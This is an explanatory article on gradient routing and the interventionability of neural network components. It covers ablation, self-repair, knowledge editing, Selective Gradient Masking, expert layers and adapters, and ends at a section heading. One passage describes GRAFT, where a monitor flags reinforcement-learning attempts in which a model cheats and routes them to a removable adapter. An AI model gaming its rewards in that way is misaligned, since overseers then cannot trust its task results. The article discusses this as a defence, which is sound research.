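# Gradient routing and the interventionability of neural network components

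## What makes one part of a neural network hard to change on its own?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values, called weights, and training uses examples to set them. Modern language models have billions of weights. Nobody decides in advance which weights will hold a given fact or skill, and it is hard to find out after training. This is a problem when someone wants to change one thing about a trained model and leave the rest alone, for example to correct an outdated fact or remove knowledge that would help an attacker.

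Interventionability is the degree to which changing one component of a network has a predictable effect on one behaviour and little effect on others. Researchers have tried two ways of building this property into a network from the start. Gradient routing controls which parts of the network each piece of training data can update. Other work changes the architecture, the fixed plan of how the parts connect, for instance by splitting the network's internal state into separate streams.

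### How a network learns

Training repeats two steps. In the forward pass, the network turns an input into an output, layer by layer. For a language model, the input is text and the output is a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how wrong that output was, and it is high if the model gave little probability to the token that came next. The backward pass, or backpropagation, works from the loss back through the same layers, using the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to each value in the network. Training then uses the gradient to change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

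Gradients flow backward along the connections used in the forward pass, so by default each training example can update every weight that contributed to the output. A stop-gradient, or detach, blocks the gradient through a value without changing the value itself. Later layers still use the value, but that use doesn't update the weights that produced it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for example, describes methods for making a model's answer depend on its written reasoning rather than directly on the prompt. One method stops the answer tokens from attending to the prompt during training, which changes the forward pass. Another leaves the forward pass unchanged and blocks only the gradients along the same path, so the answer still draws on the prompt.

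### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. From there it keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at position $i$ as a plain sum:

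$$x_i = \mathrm{emb}(t_i) + \mathrm{pos}(i) + \sum_{c} \Delta_c(i)$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}(t_i)$ is the token's embedding, $\mathrm{pos}(i)$ encodes its position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is what an earlier component $c$ has added. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use heavily, the vector has 768 numbers. The model's 144 attention heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons all share these numbers.

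Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions it can see, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula, in which $d_k$ is the length of a key:

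$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

An output matrix then maps the results of all the heads in a layer back into the residual stream. The feed-forward layer, which follows attention in most designs, works on each position separately. Each of its neurons measures how strongly the stream points in one direction, passes that number through a nonlinear function, and adds another direction, scaled by the result, to the stream.

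### Removing, replacing and scaling a component

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. Wang considers mean ablation more conservative because later layers have adapted to that average, so zeroing the output causes extra damage that makes the component look more important than it is. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run, such as one on a different prompt.

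Scaling is the graded version. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, put a gate $g_i$ on the contribution $c_i$ of each head in a layer, with $r$ for everything else in the stream:

$$z = r + \sum_i g_i c_i$$

When every gate is 1, the model runs as normal. Setting a gate to 0 ablates its head, a value between 0 and 1 weakens the head's output, and a value above 1 strengthens it.

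Small differences in how an attention head is ablated can greatly change the measured effect. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of ablating each of GPT-2's 144 heads on a copying task. The correct method ablates the head before the output matrix, while the naive one does so after it, where the contributions of different heads have already mixed. The effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057.

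### Four tests of interventionability

A change to one part of a network should affect the target behaviour and leave other behaviour mostly unchanged. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) measures both for edits to facts. The rewrite score is the rise in the probability of the new answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise, and the paraphrase score is the same measurement on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score measures whether predictions about similar subjects stay the same. For example, an edit about Paris should not change the model's predictions about Marseille.

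The third test is whether the effect grows smoothly with the size of the change. Without a smooth response, nobody can confidently set the strength of an intervention. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found one in one of three runs of a tiny transformer that had learned addition and subtraction. As Quirke increased the strength of one direction in the residual stream, the rate at which the model switched to the other operation rose steadily from 0.04 to 0.94.

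The last test is whether an intervention's effect survives further training. If a little ordinary fine-tuning brings a behaviour back, the intervention suppressed the behaviour but left most of the mechanism that produces it in place. This test matters most for models with downloadable weights, because anyone can train them further.

### Everything writes to the same vector

Ordinary transformers do badly on these tests, in large part because all their components share the residual stream. Wang used the weights alone to measure how closely the directions each head writes align with the directions later heads read. In seven models, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance, some more closely aligned and others less. Randomly initialised models were at chance level, so training creates these connections. A change to one head can therefore reach many later components,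 which can respond to it.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that, even without an intervention, each layer in five of seven model families tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added to the residual stream. In those families, the cosine similarity between consecutive layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern was absent early in training and appeared during pretraining. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution caused the next layer's correction to change to match.

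This makes the third test harder to pass, because a stronger push triggers a stronger correction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the correction helps explain why steering, which changes behaviour by amplifying a feature inside the model, often needs extreme amplification. The link to steering is an interpretation. The correction also cannot account for all compensation after ablation, because it is missing from GPT-2, where other researchers have documented much of that compensation.

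### The Hydra effect

The best-known account of that compensation is *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model on prompts that call for a fact. It used two measures. The direct effect is what a layer's output contributes to the score of the model's preferred next token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers ablate the layer and let the change affect the rest of the network. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also break things downstream.

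The reason was self-repair. When one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, and late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. These changes were strongest when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads, though they note that the network only partly recovers.

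Kevin Wang and colleagues had already reported "backup heads" in GPT-2 small and guessed that they came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. McGrath and colleagues ruled out that explanation for their 2023 results, because their model was trained without dropout. They conjecture instead that gradient descent sometimes breaks a component during training and so favours networks that still work when one fails, but they did not test this. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports the effect in toy models, so it does not require a large model.

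A toy equation from McGrath and colleagues shows why backups are hard to see. Let the output be $y = x + f(x,u)$, where $x$ normally equals the signal $u$, and $f$ is zero when $x = u$ and equals $u$ otherwise. In the intact network, $f$ contributes nothing and appears unnecessary. But if $x$ is set to zero, $f$ supplies the missing signal and the output is still $u$.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. In their example, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three heads write the name "Mary" to the output. Removing all three changes the model's margin in favour of the right name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the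 backups as well caused 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

Their method looks for heads whose ablation does more damage once the main heads have been removed. It scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. So their method can find backups, but only if the user already knows which main components to remove first.

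### How much one group of heads accounts for

Induction heads give a cleaner measurement of redundancy. These heads let a model copy by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieving the token that followed it. Wang gave six models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much lower the loss was on the repeat. Random tokens are unpredictable, so any gain comes from copying. Wang then ablated the five strongest induction heads in each model, as well as a larger group of heads identified as closely connected from the weights alone. The table gives the share of the copying gain that each ablation removed.

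| Model | Five strongest induction heads | Connected group without them | Whole group (number of heads) | Same number of random heads from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% (30) | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% (184) | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% (32) | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% (25) | 6.9% |
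| Pythia 2.8B | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% (443) | 2.9% |

The five heads thus accounted for between 3.6% and 63.7% of the capability. The 63.7% figure, from GPT-Neo, deserves little weight because ablating even random sets of 32 heads in that model destroyed most of the gain, and Wang reports the model as a caveat. Excluding GPT-Neo, the range is still 3.6% to 60.8%. Someone who had tested only GPT-2 medium might have concluded that its induction heads hardly matter for copying.

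Removing the whole group works much better than removing the five heads alone, and is a large enough intervention to pass the first test. But it starts to fail the second, because it raised GPT-2 small's loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats (the usual unit of loss), compared with 0.09 for the five heads.

Redundancy also seems to grow with scale. Chen and colleagues switched off one head and measured how much of the resulting change in output they could undo by turning another head in the same layer up or down. In the Qwen2.5 family of language models, the best substitute undid 27% of the change on average at 1.5 billion parameters and 44% at 14 billion. Some of this rise occurs because larger models have more heads to choose from, but in this family the rise persisted when the researchers fixed the number of candidates. Factors other than size also matter. When five heads were removed, Pythia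 2.8B, the largest model in Wang's head ablations, lost far more of its copying than the smaller GPT-2 large did.

### Passing the usual checks is not enough

Even a head that clearly matters may not do the job researchers assign to it. Quirke's stress test covers three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and simple tasks such as arithmetic, comparisons and dates. It begins with three standard checks. Removing the head should hurt performance on the task, a simple classifier should be able to read task information from the head's activation, and restoring the original activation should restore performance. Quirke then adds a harder requirement that moving the activation into another prompt should also transfer its computation.

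One head in a Qwen model passed some of the checks but failed another. It belongs to a set of five heads whose removal badly damaged the model's performance on questions about clock times, and restoring its activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage done by its own removal. Quirke then moved its activation from a time-addition prompt into a time-subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, but an activation from another time-subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338. The patch had carried over something general about the prompt, and there was no sign of a specific instruction to add.

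In Quirke's main comparison, eight heads or sets of heads passed all three standard checks, but none passed the fourth. The full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the patching method may be too weak. In a separate check, patching a known task state into a prompt that left the task open raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800, but the same state had no effect when the prompt explicitly gave the opposite instruction. A portable state could still exist in components that Quirke did not test. The result is still discouraging for interventionability, because knowing that a head was necessary was not enough to predict what changing its contents would do.

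### Where something happens and where to edit it

Hase and colleagues tested the natural assumption that a fact should be edited where the model stores it. They used causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues had introduced. The method first runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and records the activations. It then runs the prompt again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject's name, which in this example cuts the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Finally, it copies the clean activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run. The more the probability recovers, the more information about the fact those layers carried.

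Hase and colleagues compared these tracing results with the success of ROME, an editing method that rewrites a fact by a small change to one feed-forward layer, on 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew. At the layer that ROME normally edits, the two were slightly negatively correlated (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers to explain. The edit therefore worked even at layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

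Earlier work used classifiers to identify 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads as the location of truthfulness, and simple edits at those heads worked better than the same edits at random heads. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at each location. With these optimal edits, random heads did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they tested 24 random heads one at a time, editing just one head was enough for five of them. A likely reason is that heads share a residual stream, so a well-chosen write from many different places can override what the rest of the network contributes.

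Later results are more mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) finds that causal tracing is unstable even for one fact, with three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location pointing to layers 16, 12 and 20. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The rank correlation between tracing and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working well past the layers that tracing identified.

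*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language-model agents. It compares updating only the layers picked out by a causal analysis with updating all layers, and finds that localising the updates sometimes helps. It proposed two rules for predicting when localised updates would work better, one of them based on the depth of the most important layers, but both failed on new cases, and there is still no reliable way to predict this.

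### Building separable parts in advance

All of these interventions came after training had spread the work across the network. Developers could instead separate the parts beforehand, either by sending the gradients from chosen data only to chosen weights or by building boundaries into the architecture. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) takes the second approach, splitting the residual stream in two so that attention writes to one part and the feed-forward layers write to the other. Some evidence suggests that design can help. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with an addressable memory in which one dominant site controls each fact, and the model reads from the same site to answer questions that combine two facts.

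The effects of training and architecture are hard to tell apart because a new architecture usually changes both the forward pass and the gradients. Separating them takes a deliberate experiment. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026), which studies models that control robots, holds the forward computation fixed and preserves, blocks or redirects only the gradient that returns through attention. Even then, when two streams shared weights, one could still learn indirectly from the other's updates. Can training or architecture create separable parts in advance, and if so, which of the two is responsible?

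## How do gradient masks decide where something is learned?

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that changes only the gradients in backpropagation. The architecture and the forward pass stay the same, and the whole network still computes every answer, so any difference from an ordinarily trained network must come from the gradients.

Developers usually use gradient routing to remove knowledge from a model. They send the gradients from the forget data, which contains that knowledge, to a small part of the network. Deleting that part after training should then remove the knowledge. The retain data covers everything the model should still handle well afterwards.

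### A weight on every connection

The definition uses the computational graph, which lists every calculation in the network. Its nodes are values, such as weights, activations and the loss itself. An edge runs from node $v$ to node $u$ if the calculation of $u$ uses $v$ directly. Gradient routing gives each edge a number $\alpha$ for each data point and multiplies the gradient by that number as it passes backward:

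$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u \in \mathrm{child}(v)} \alpha^{i}_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L(z_i)}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

Here $z_i$ is the $i$-th data point and $L(z_i)$ is its loss. The children of $v$ are the nodes that use $v$ directly. The last factor is the ordinary derivative of $u$ with respect to $v$. The tilde marks a routed derivative, which the weights $\alpha$ may have altered. The calculation starts at the loss, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1.

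If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is the chain rule, and training is ordinary backpropagation. A value of 0 blocks the gradient along that edge, and 0.5 halves it. A negative value reverses it, so training on the data point moves the weights behind that edge towards a higher loss.

Applying the formula repeatedly gives one term for each path from $v$ to the loss, multiplied by all the values of $\alpha$ along that path. A single zero removes that path's term, but a weight stops learning from a data point only if every path from the weight to the loss contains a zero, and the residual stream in a transformer creates many paths.

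Storing a separate number for every edge and data point would take far too much memory. Cloud and colleagues instead give whole groups of data the same mask and apply it at a few places in the network. This adds negligible computation compared with the matrix multiplications that training already needs.

### One line of code

In PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, the mask takes one line after each chosen layer:

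```python
x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()
```

`act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` is the stop-gradient operation. In the forward pass, the two terms add up to `act` whatever the mask. In the backward pass, only the first term carries a gradient, and the mask multiplies that gradient.

Suppose `act` is 3. The line then passes 3 to later layers whatever the mask is, and the mask changes only the gradient. A mask of 0 gives 0 + 3 = 3 and blocks the gradient. A mask of 0.25 gives 0.75 + 2.25 = 3 and lets a quarter of the gradient through. A mask of −1 gives −3 + 6 = 3 and reverses the gradient.

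The mask can have a different entry for each number in the layer's output. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. The mask sent gradients for digits 0–4 through one half of those numbers and gradients for digits 5–9 through the other half. In a language model, they sent the gradients for the token "California" through a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18.

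To make knowledge removable, Cloud and colleagues added 64 neurons to chosen feed-forward layers of a small language model. Forget tokens updated the new neurons fully, but their updates to the original neurons were multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1. This weight depended on how common the token was in the forget data compared with the retain data. Choosing such masks, much like choosing an architecture, relies on intuition and small trial runs. For instance, the target must be large enough to learn what is sent to it. Cloud and colleagues also tried attention heads as the target, but removing them greatly reduced performance on the retain data.

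### A worked example

A network with four weights can show what this kind of mask does and doesn't block. The input $x$ feeds two hidden units, $h_1 = w_1x$ and $h_2 = w_2x$. The output is $y = v_1h_1 + v_2h_2$, and the loss is $(y-t)^2/2$ for a target $t$. Let $x = 1$, $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$, $v_1 = v_2 = 1$ and $t = 2$, with a learning rate of 0.1.

The output is 1, so the error $y - t$ is −1. The gradient for each $w$ is the error times $v$ times $x$, which is −1. The gradient for each $v$ is the error times $h$, which is −0.5. One ordinary training step subtracts a tenth of each gradient, which raises both $w$s to 0.6 and both $v$s to 1.05.

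Suppose this data point belongs to the forget data and only $h_1$ should learn from it. We can mask the gradient at the activation $h_2$, as the line of code does, or compute all the gradients normally and then discard those of the parameters $w_2$ and $v_2$. The table shows the network after one step. Its last column gives the gradient of the loss with respect to $x$, which an earlier layer would receive during that step.

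| | $w_1$ | $v_1$ | $w_2$ | $v_2$ | Output | Output without $h_1$ | Gradient at $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | – |
| No mask | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.26 | 0.63 | −1 |
| Activation mask on $h_2$ | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.155 | 0.525 | −0.5 |
| Parameter mask on $w_2$ and $v_2$ | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 | 0.5 | −1 |

The activation mask freezes $w_2$ but not $v_2$. It blocks the gradient along the edge from $h_2$ to $y$, which is the only path from $w_2$ to the loss. But $v_2$ has its own edge to $y$. Its gradient is the error times the value of $h_2$, and a stop-gradient doesn't change that value, so training still changes $v_2$. After $h_1$ is removed, the output is 0.525, slightly closer to the target than it was before training. This is leakage, because some of what the network learned from the forget data ended up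 outside the part meant for it. With the parameter mask, the output without $h_1$ is the same as before training.

One step leaks 0.025, compared with a gain of 0.13 with no mask. But the leak grows as the step repeats. By the time the full output reaches 2, the output without $h_1$ is about 0.62 under the activation mask and still 0.5 under the parameter mask.

Both masks fit the general definition. The parameter mask puts its zeros on the edges that leave $w_2$ and $v_2$. Cloud and colleagues note that masking only edges that leave parameters amounts to choosing a separate learning rate for each parameter on each data point.

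### What earlier layers receive

The two masks also affect earlier layers differently. In the example, the gradient at $x$ is the sum of −0.5 through $h_1$ and −0.5 through $h_2$. The activation mask removes the second term, which halves the gradient. The parameter mask leaves both terms, because it acts only when the optimiser is about to change a weight.

In a real layer, where $x$ is a vector, an activation mask can change the direction of the gradient as well as its size. Earlier weights then learn as if the masked units did not depend on $x$, although they do. In a transformer, the residual stream reduces this effect because some of the gradient bypasses the masked layer.

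However, the intact gradient can train any earlier weight that has no mask of its own, so a developer who wants no leakage must mask every parameter outside the target, in every layer. Parameter masks are also less convenient when a batch mixes several kinds of data. Training software normally adds up a weight's gradients over the whole batch, and the share that came from one document can't be discarded afterward. The developer therefore has to sort the data into separate batches or run separate backward passes. Activation masks avoid this problem because they can differ from one token to the next.

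### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, introduced Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a method based on parameter masks. It assigns a few attention heads and feed-forward hidden units in every transformer block to the forget data, and the rest to the retain data. In a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they assigned the forget data one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block.

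A hidden unit's weights include those leading into it ($w$ in the example), its bias, and those leading out of it ($v$). A head's weights include its query, key and value matrices, and the rows of the output matrix that multiply its result. The output biases of the attention and feed-forward layers belong to no single head or unit, so they count as retain weights. The token embeddings usually count as retain weights too, but Shilov and colleagues let both kinds of data update them when the forget data was Spanish and the retain data English, because Spanish text has many tokens that English text lacks.

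Training then handles three kinds of data differently:

| Data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Whole network | Gradients of retain weights set to zero | Forget weights |
| Unlabelled data | Whole network | Normal | All weights |
| Labelled retain data | Forget weights set to zero | Normal | Retain weights |

During training, the forget weights are zero only while the model processes labelled retain data. They need no gradient mask then, because units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero produce no output and receive no gradient. After training, the developer permanently sets the forget weights to zero.

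Temporarily zeroing weights in the four-weight network trains the retain part to work without $h_1$ before $h_1$ is deleted. For a retain example with a target of 1, the original weights already give an output of 1 when both units are active, so the loss is zero and nothing changes. Deleting $h_1$ later would then cut the output to 0.5. If $w_1$ and $v_1$ are instead zero during the forward pass, the output is 0.5 and the error is −0.5. One step then raises $w_2$ to 0.55 and $v_2$ to 1.025, which increases the output without $h_1$ to 0.564.

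Cloud and colleagues dealt with this problem after the deletion, by fine-tuning for a few steps on retain data. Their method therefore leaves the forward pass unchanged during the main training run, while SGTM alters it for some of the data. If a part trained with SGTM turns out to be easy to remove, the altered forward pass may be part of the reason, along with gradient masking.

Only a minority of ordinary text gets this treatment. In the Wikipedia experiment, 10% of the articles outside biology were treated as labelled retain data and the other 90% as unlabelled. In the bilingual experiment, the split was 25% to 75%. Documents that a classifier cannot sort with confidence also go in the unlabelled group. If some of them contain forget material, both parts of the network can learn from it. The method then depends on absorption, a tendency for the forget part to learn most of that material.

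### Does closing the leak help?

Shilov and colleagues compared several masking methods by training models on Wikipedia and then removing their knowledge of biology. SGTM had the best trade-off between a high loss on biology and a low loss on other topics. The 2024 method did much worse. Its final losses were roughly those that a model trained without the biology articles had reached after a fifth of its training.

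They blame two features of the 2024 method. It disturbs the gradients that pass back through the masked activations, and it lets more forget data into the rest of the network. Some of that data leaks through layers with no mask, and the rest leaks through the down-projections, the matrices that write the results of attention and of the hidden units back into the residual stream. These matrices play the role of $v_2$ in the worked example.

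That comparison changes several things at once, so it cannot show how much each one matters. A narrower test kept SGTM but let both kinds of data update the down-projections, which were not removed afterwards. Compared with full SGTM, the model had a lower loss on the retain data but a worse overall trade-off. Restricting these updates therefore improves removal but somewhat reduces general performance, at least in a model of this size.

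Another variant switched off the retain heads and units in the forward pass whenever the model processed forget data. This also keeps their incoming weights from learning, but the forget part has to make predictions with much less help. The variant's trade-off was about as good as that from leaving out the biology articles, but took more computation to reach.

### Separating data in the forward pass

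An older approach gives each kind of data its own part of the network in both passes. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *DEMix Layers*, replaced every feed-forward layer of a transformer with a set of experts, which are separate feed-forward networks of the original size. They had eight experts per layer for eight sources of text, including court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. The layer computes

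$$\mathrm{FFN}(h) = \sum_j g_j \, \mathrm{FFN}_j(h)$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for the expert that matches the document's source and 0 for all the others. Many other expert models learn to choose an expert for each token. In DEMix training the label decides, and every token in a sequence goes to the same expert. The zeros also block gradients, so an expert learns only from its own source.

If the worked example used an expert layer, only $h_1$ would process the forget data. The output would start at 0.5 instead of 1, and the larger error would raise $w_1$ to 0.65 and $v_1$ to 1.075 in one step. $w_2$ and $v_2$ would not change. But $h_1$ would have to learn to produce the whole target of 2, whereas under a gradient mask $h_2$ supplies its 0.5 and $h_1$ learns the rest.

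According to Cloud and colleagues, the main difference between the two methods is that DEMix ties where learning happens to where computation happens, while gradient routing separates them. In DEMix, an expert cannot use a feature that another expert has learned, so several experts may have to learn the same feature. DEMix allows no absorption for the same reason. If unlabelled virology text goes to the general expert, that expert must learn virology itself, because the virology expert takes no part in the prediction.

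The separation isn't complete either, because every source updates the shared attention layers and embeddings. Removing an expert leaves whatever those layers learned from its text. Separate experts also take up memory. DEMix's largest model had 7 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for the ordinary transformer that needed the same computation per update.

### Adapters on a frozen model

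Developers can also train the main network first, freeze it, and put the new knowledge into added parts. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small modules called adapters into BERT, a Google language model. Each adapter compresses a vector of $d$ numbers to $m$ numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to $d$ and adds it to the original vector. An adapter has $2md + d + m$ parameters, which is 132,160 when $d = 1{,}024$ and $m = 64$, or about an eighth as many as one $d \times d$ matrix.

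The adapters start with weights near zero, so at first they barely change what the model does. Training then updates them, along with new normalisation parameters and a new output layer for the task. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, writes the procedure as

$$\Phi^* \leftarrow \arg\min_{\Phi} L(D; \{\Theta, \Phi\})$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the frozen weights, $\Phi$ for the trainable ones and $D$ for the new data. In terms of gradient routing, this is a parameter mask that stays the same for every data point.

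Removing everything that was added for a task then restores the original model exactly, with no leakage from the new data. But the original model must not already contain what the adapter is supposed to hold. Cloud and colleagues warn that training a small set of parameters may only activate an ability that the rest of the network already has, and removing those parameters would leave the ability in place.

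An adapter isolates dangerous knowledge well only if the developer first trains the main model on data without it, which requires good labels. SGTM resembles adapter training when it processes forget data, because the whole network computes but only a small part learns. Unlike in adapter training, the rest of the network keeps learning from other data in the same run, and the two parts develop together.

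### Combining the designs

Two methods from 2026 combine these ideas. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM gives each feed-forward layer a large shared core and one small module for each sensitive subject. In an 800-million-parameter model, the core had 6,400 hidden units per layer and each of the four modules had 640.

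When GRAM trains on virology text, the core and the virology module run and the other modules are off. The module always learns from the text, while the core and all the other shared weights learn from it only with a set probability, 0.5 in that model. A higher probability improves the model's knowledge of the subject but makes that knowledge harder to remove, so the developer controls how much leakage to allow by setting it. On general text the core usually runs alone, but sometimes a random module joins in so that the core learns to work with or without one. The shared core also fixes a weakness of DEMix, whose experts must each learn the basics of language from their own data.

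*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines routing with adapters. Its method, GRAFT, adds a retain adapter and a forget adapter to a frozen model and trains them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score. A monitor flags attempts in which the model cheats. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, at double strength, and all other attempts update both. After training, the developer removes the forget adapter.

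Part of the training happens with the forget adapter switched off, for much the same reason that SGTM zeroes its forget weights on retain data. Without this step, the model would never be trained directly in the form that people will use. Skipping it made no significant difference in an arithmetic and coding task. But among six toy tasks with a much smaller model, skipping it brought performance close to zero in two and below that of the untrained model in another.

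### What the optimiser does with a masked gradient

In the worked example, each weight changed in proportion to its current gradient. Language models are usually trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which also use past gradients, and this complicates masking.

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, so a weight whose gradient has just become zero still moves for a while. In SGTM's training runs, the average kept 90% of its value from one step to the next. AdamW also shrinks weights slightly at every step, whatever the gradient. A masked weight that stays in the same optimiser therefore still changes, though neither effect carries information from the forget data into it. Roland and colleagues, following Shilov and colleagues, use a separate AdamW optimiser for each set of parameters, which lets them skip a set's update entirely.

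Masks that strengthen or weaken a gradient face another problem. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If a mask doubles a weight's gradient on every data point, the estimate doubles too, and the update is the same as before. Ward and colleagues avoid this by keeping two records for each adapter:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad s \leftarrow \beta_2 s + (1-\beta_2)\,\bar{g}^{\,2}$$

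Here $g$ is the gradient after routing, $\bar{g}$ is the gradient without routing, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change. The update is proportional to $m/\sqrt{s}$. Because $s$ is computed from $\bar{g}$, routing that doubles the gradient also doubles the update.

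## What can be done with a part that was trained this way?

Once training has sent some knowledge or behaviour to a known part of a network, a developer can delete that part, switch it off or turn it up. Cloud and colleagues tried these changes in five small experiments with images, text and a simple game. To pass the four tests of interventionability, each change should alter the target behaviour, spare other behaviour, have an effect that grows smoothly with the size of the change, and survive further training.

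### Splitting a code for handwritten digits

The digit network is an autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a 32-number code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from that code. The mask assigns digits 0–4 to the top half of the code and digits 5–9 to the bottom half. If the split works, the bottom half should contain almost nothing that helps rebuild a 3.

The decoder's output can't show whether this happened, because the decoder might ignore information that is in the code. Cloud and colleagues therefore trained two extra decoders, which they call certificates. Each certificate learns to rebuild all ten digits from one half of the code, so it can learn to use any leftover information in that half. Because its gradients stop at the code, training it can't add information to the code.

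The table gives the average error per pixel of the bottom-half certificate over 20 runs. The penalties are extra terms in the loss.

| Training | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Neither, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| L1 penalty only, trained on 5–9 only | 0.27 | 0.11 |

With routing and penalties, the certificate drew digits 5–9 well and produced nearly the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4. The penalties were needed because, as the fourth row shows, even a network that had never trained on digits 0–4 produced a code from which a certificate could rebuild them. Digits share strokes and curves, so a code that describes an 8 also describes much of a 3.

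The L1 penalty deals with this. It adds 0.003 times the sum of the absolute values in the code to the loss, and the routing mask doesn't apply to it. When the image is a 3, the bottom half gets no gradient for drawing it, but the penalty still pushes that half's values towards zero. A second penalty, on correlations between the halves, improved the split but wasn't necessary. Routing with no penalties produced no split. The bottom certificate then failed on both groups of digits if the groups shared a decoder, and succeeded on both if each group had its own.

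So the result comes from routing and the penalty together, and the last row shows that the penalty can produce much of this result when the other digits are left out. The experiment tests intervention only indirectly, because it measures what each half contains and not how the original decoder behaves when half its input is removed. It does show that a decoder retrained from scratch can't recover digits 0–4 from the bottom half, as long as the encoder stays fixed. It doesn't test changes of different sizes.

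The same approach also split the internal representation of a 100-class image classifier, but the classifier's accuracy fell significantly. Brief checks suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop.

### Steering with one number

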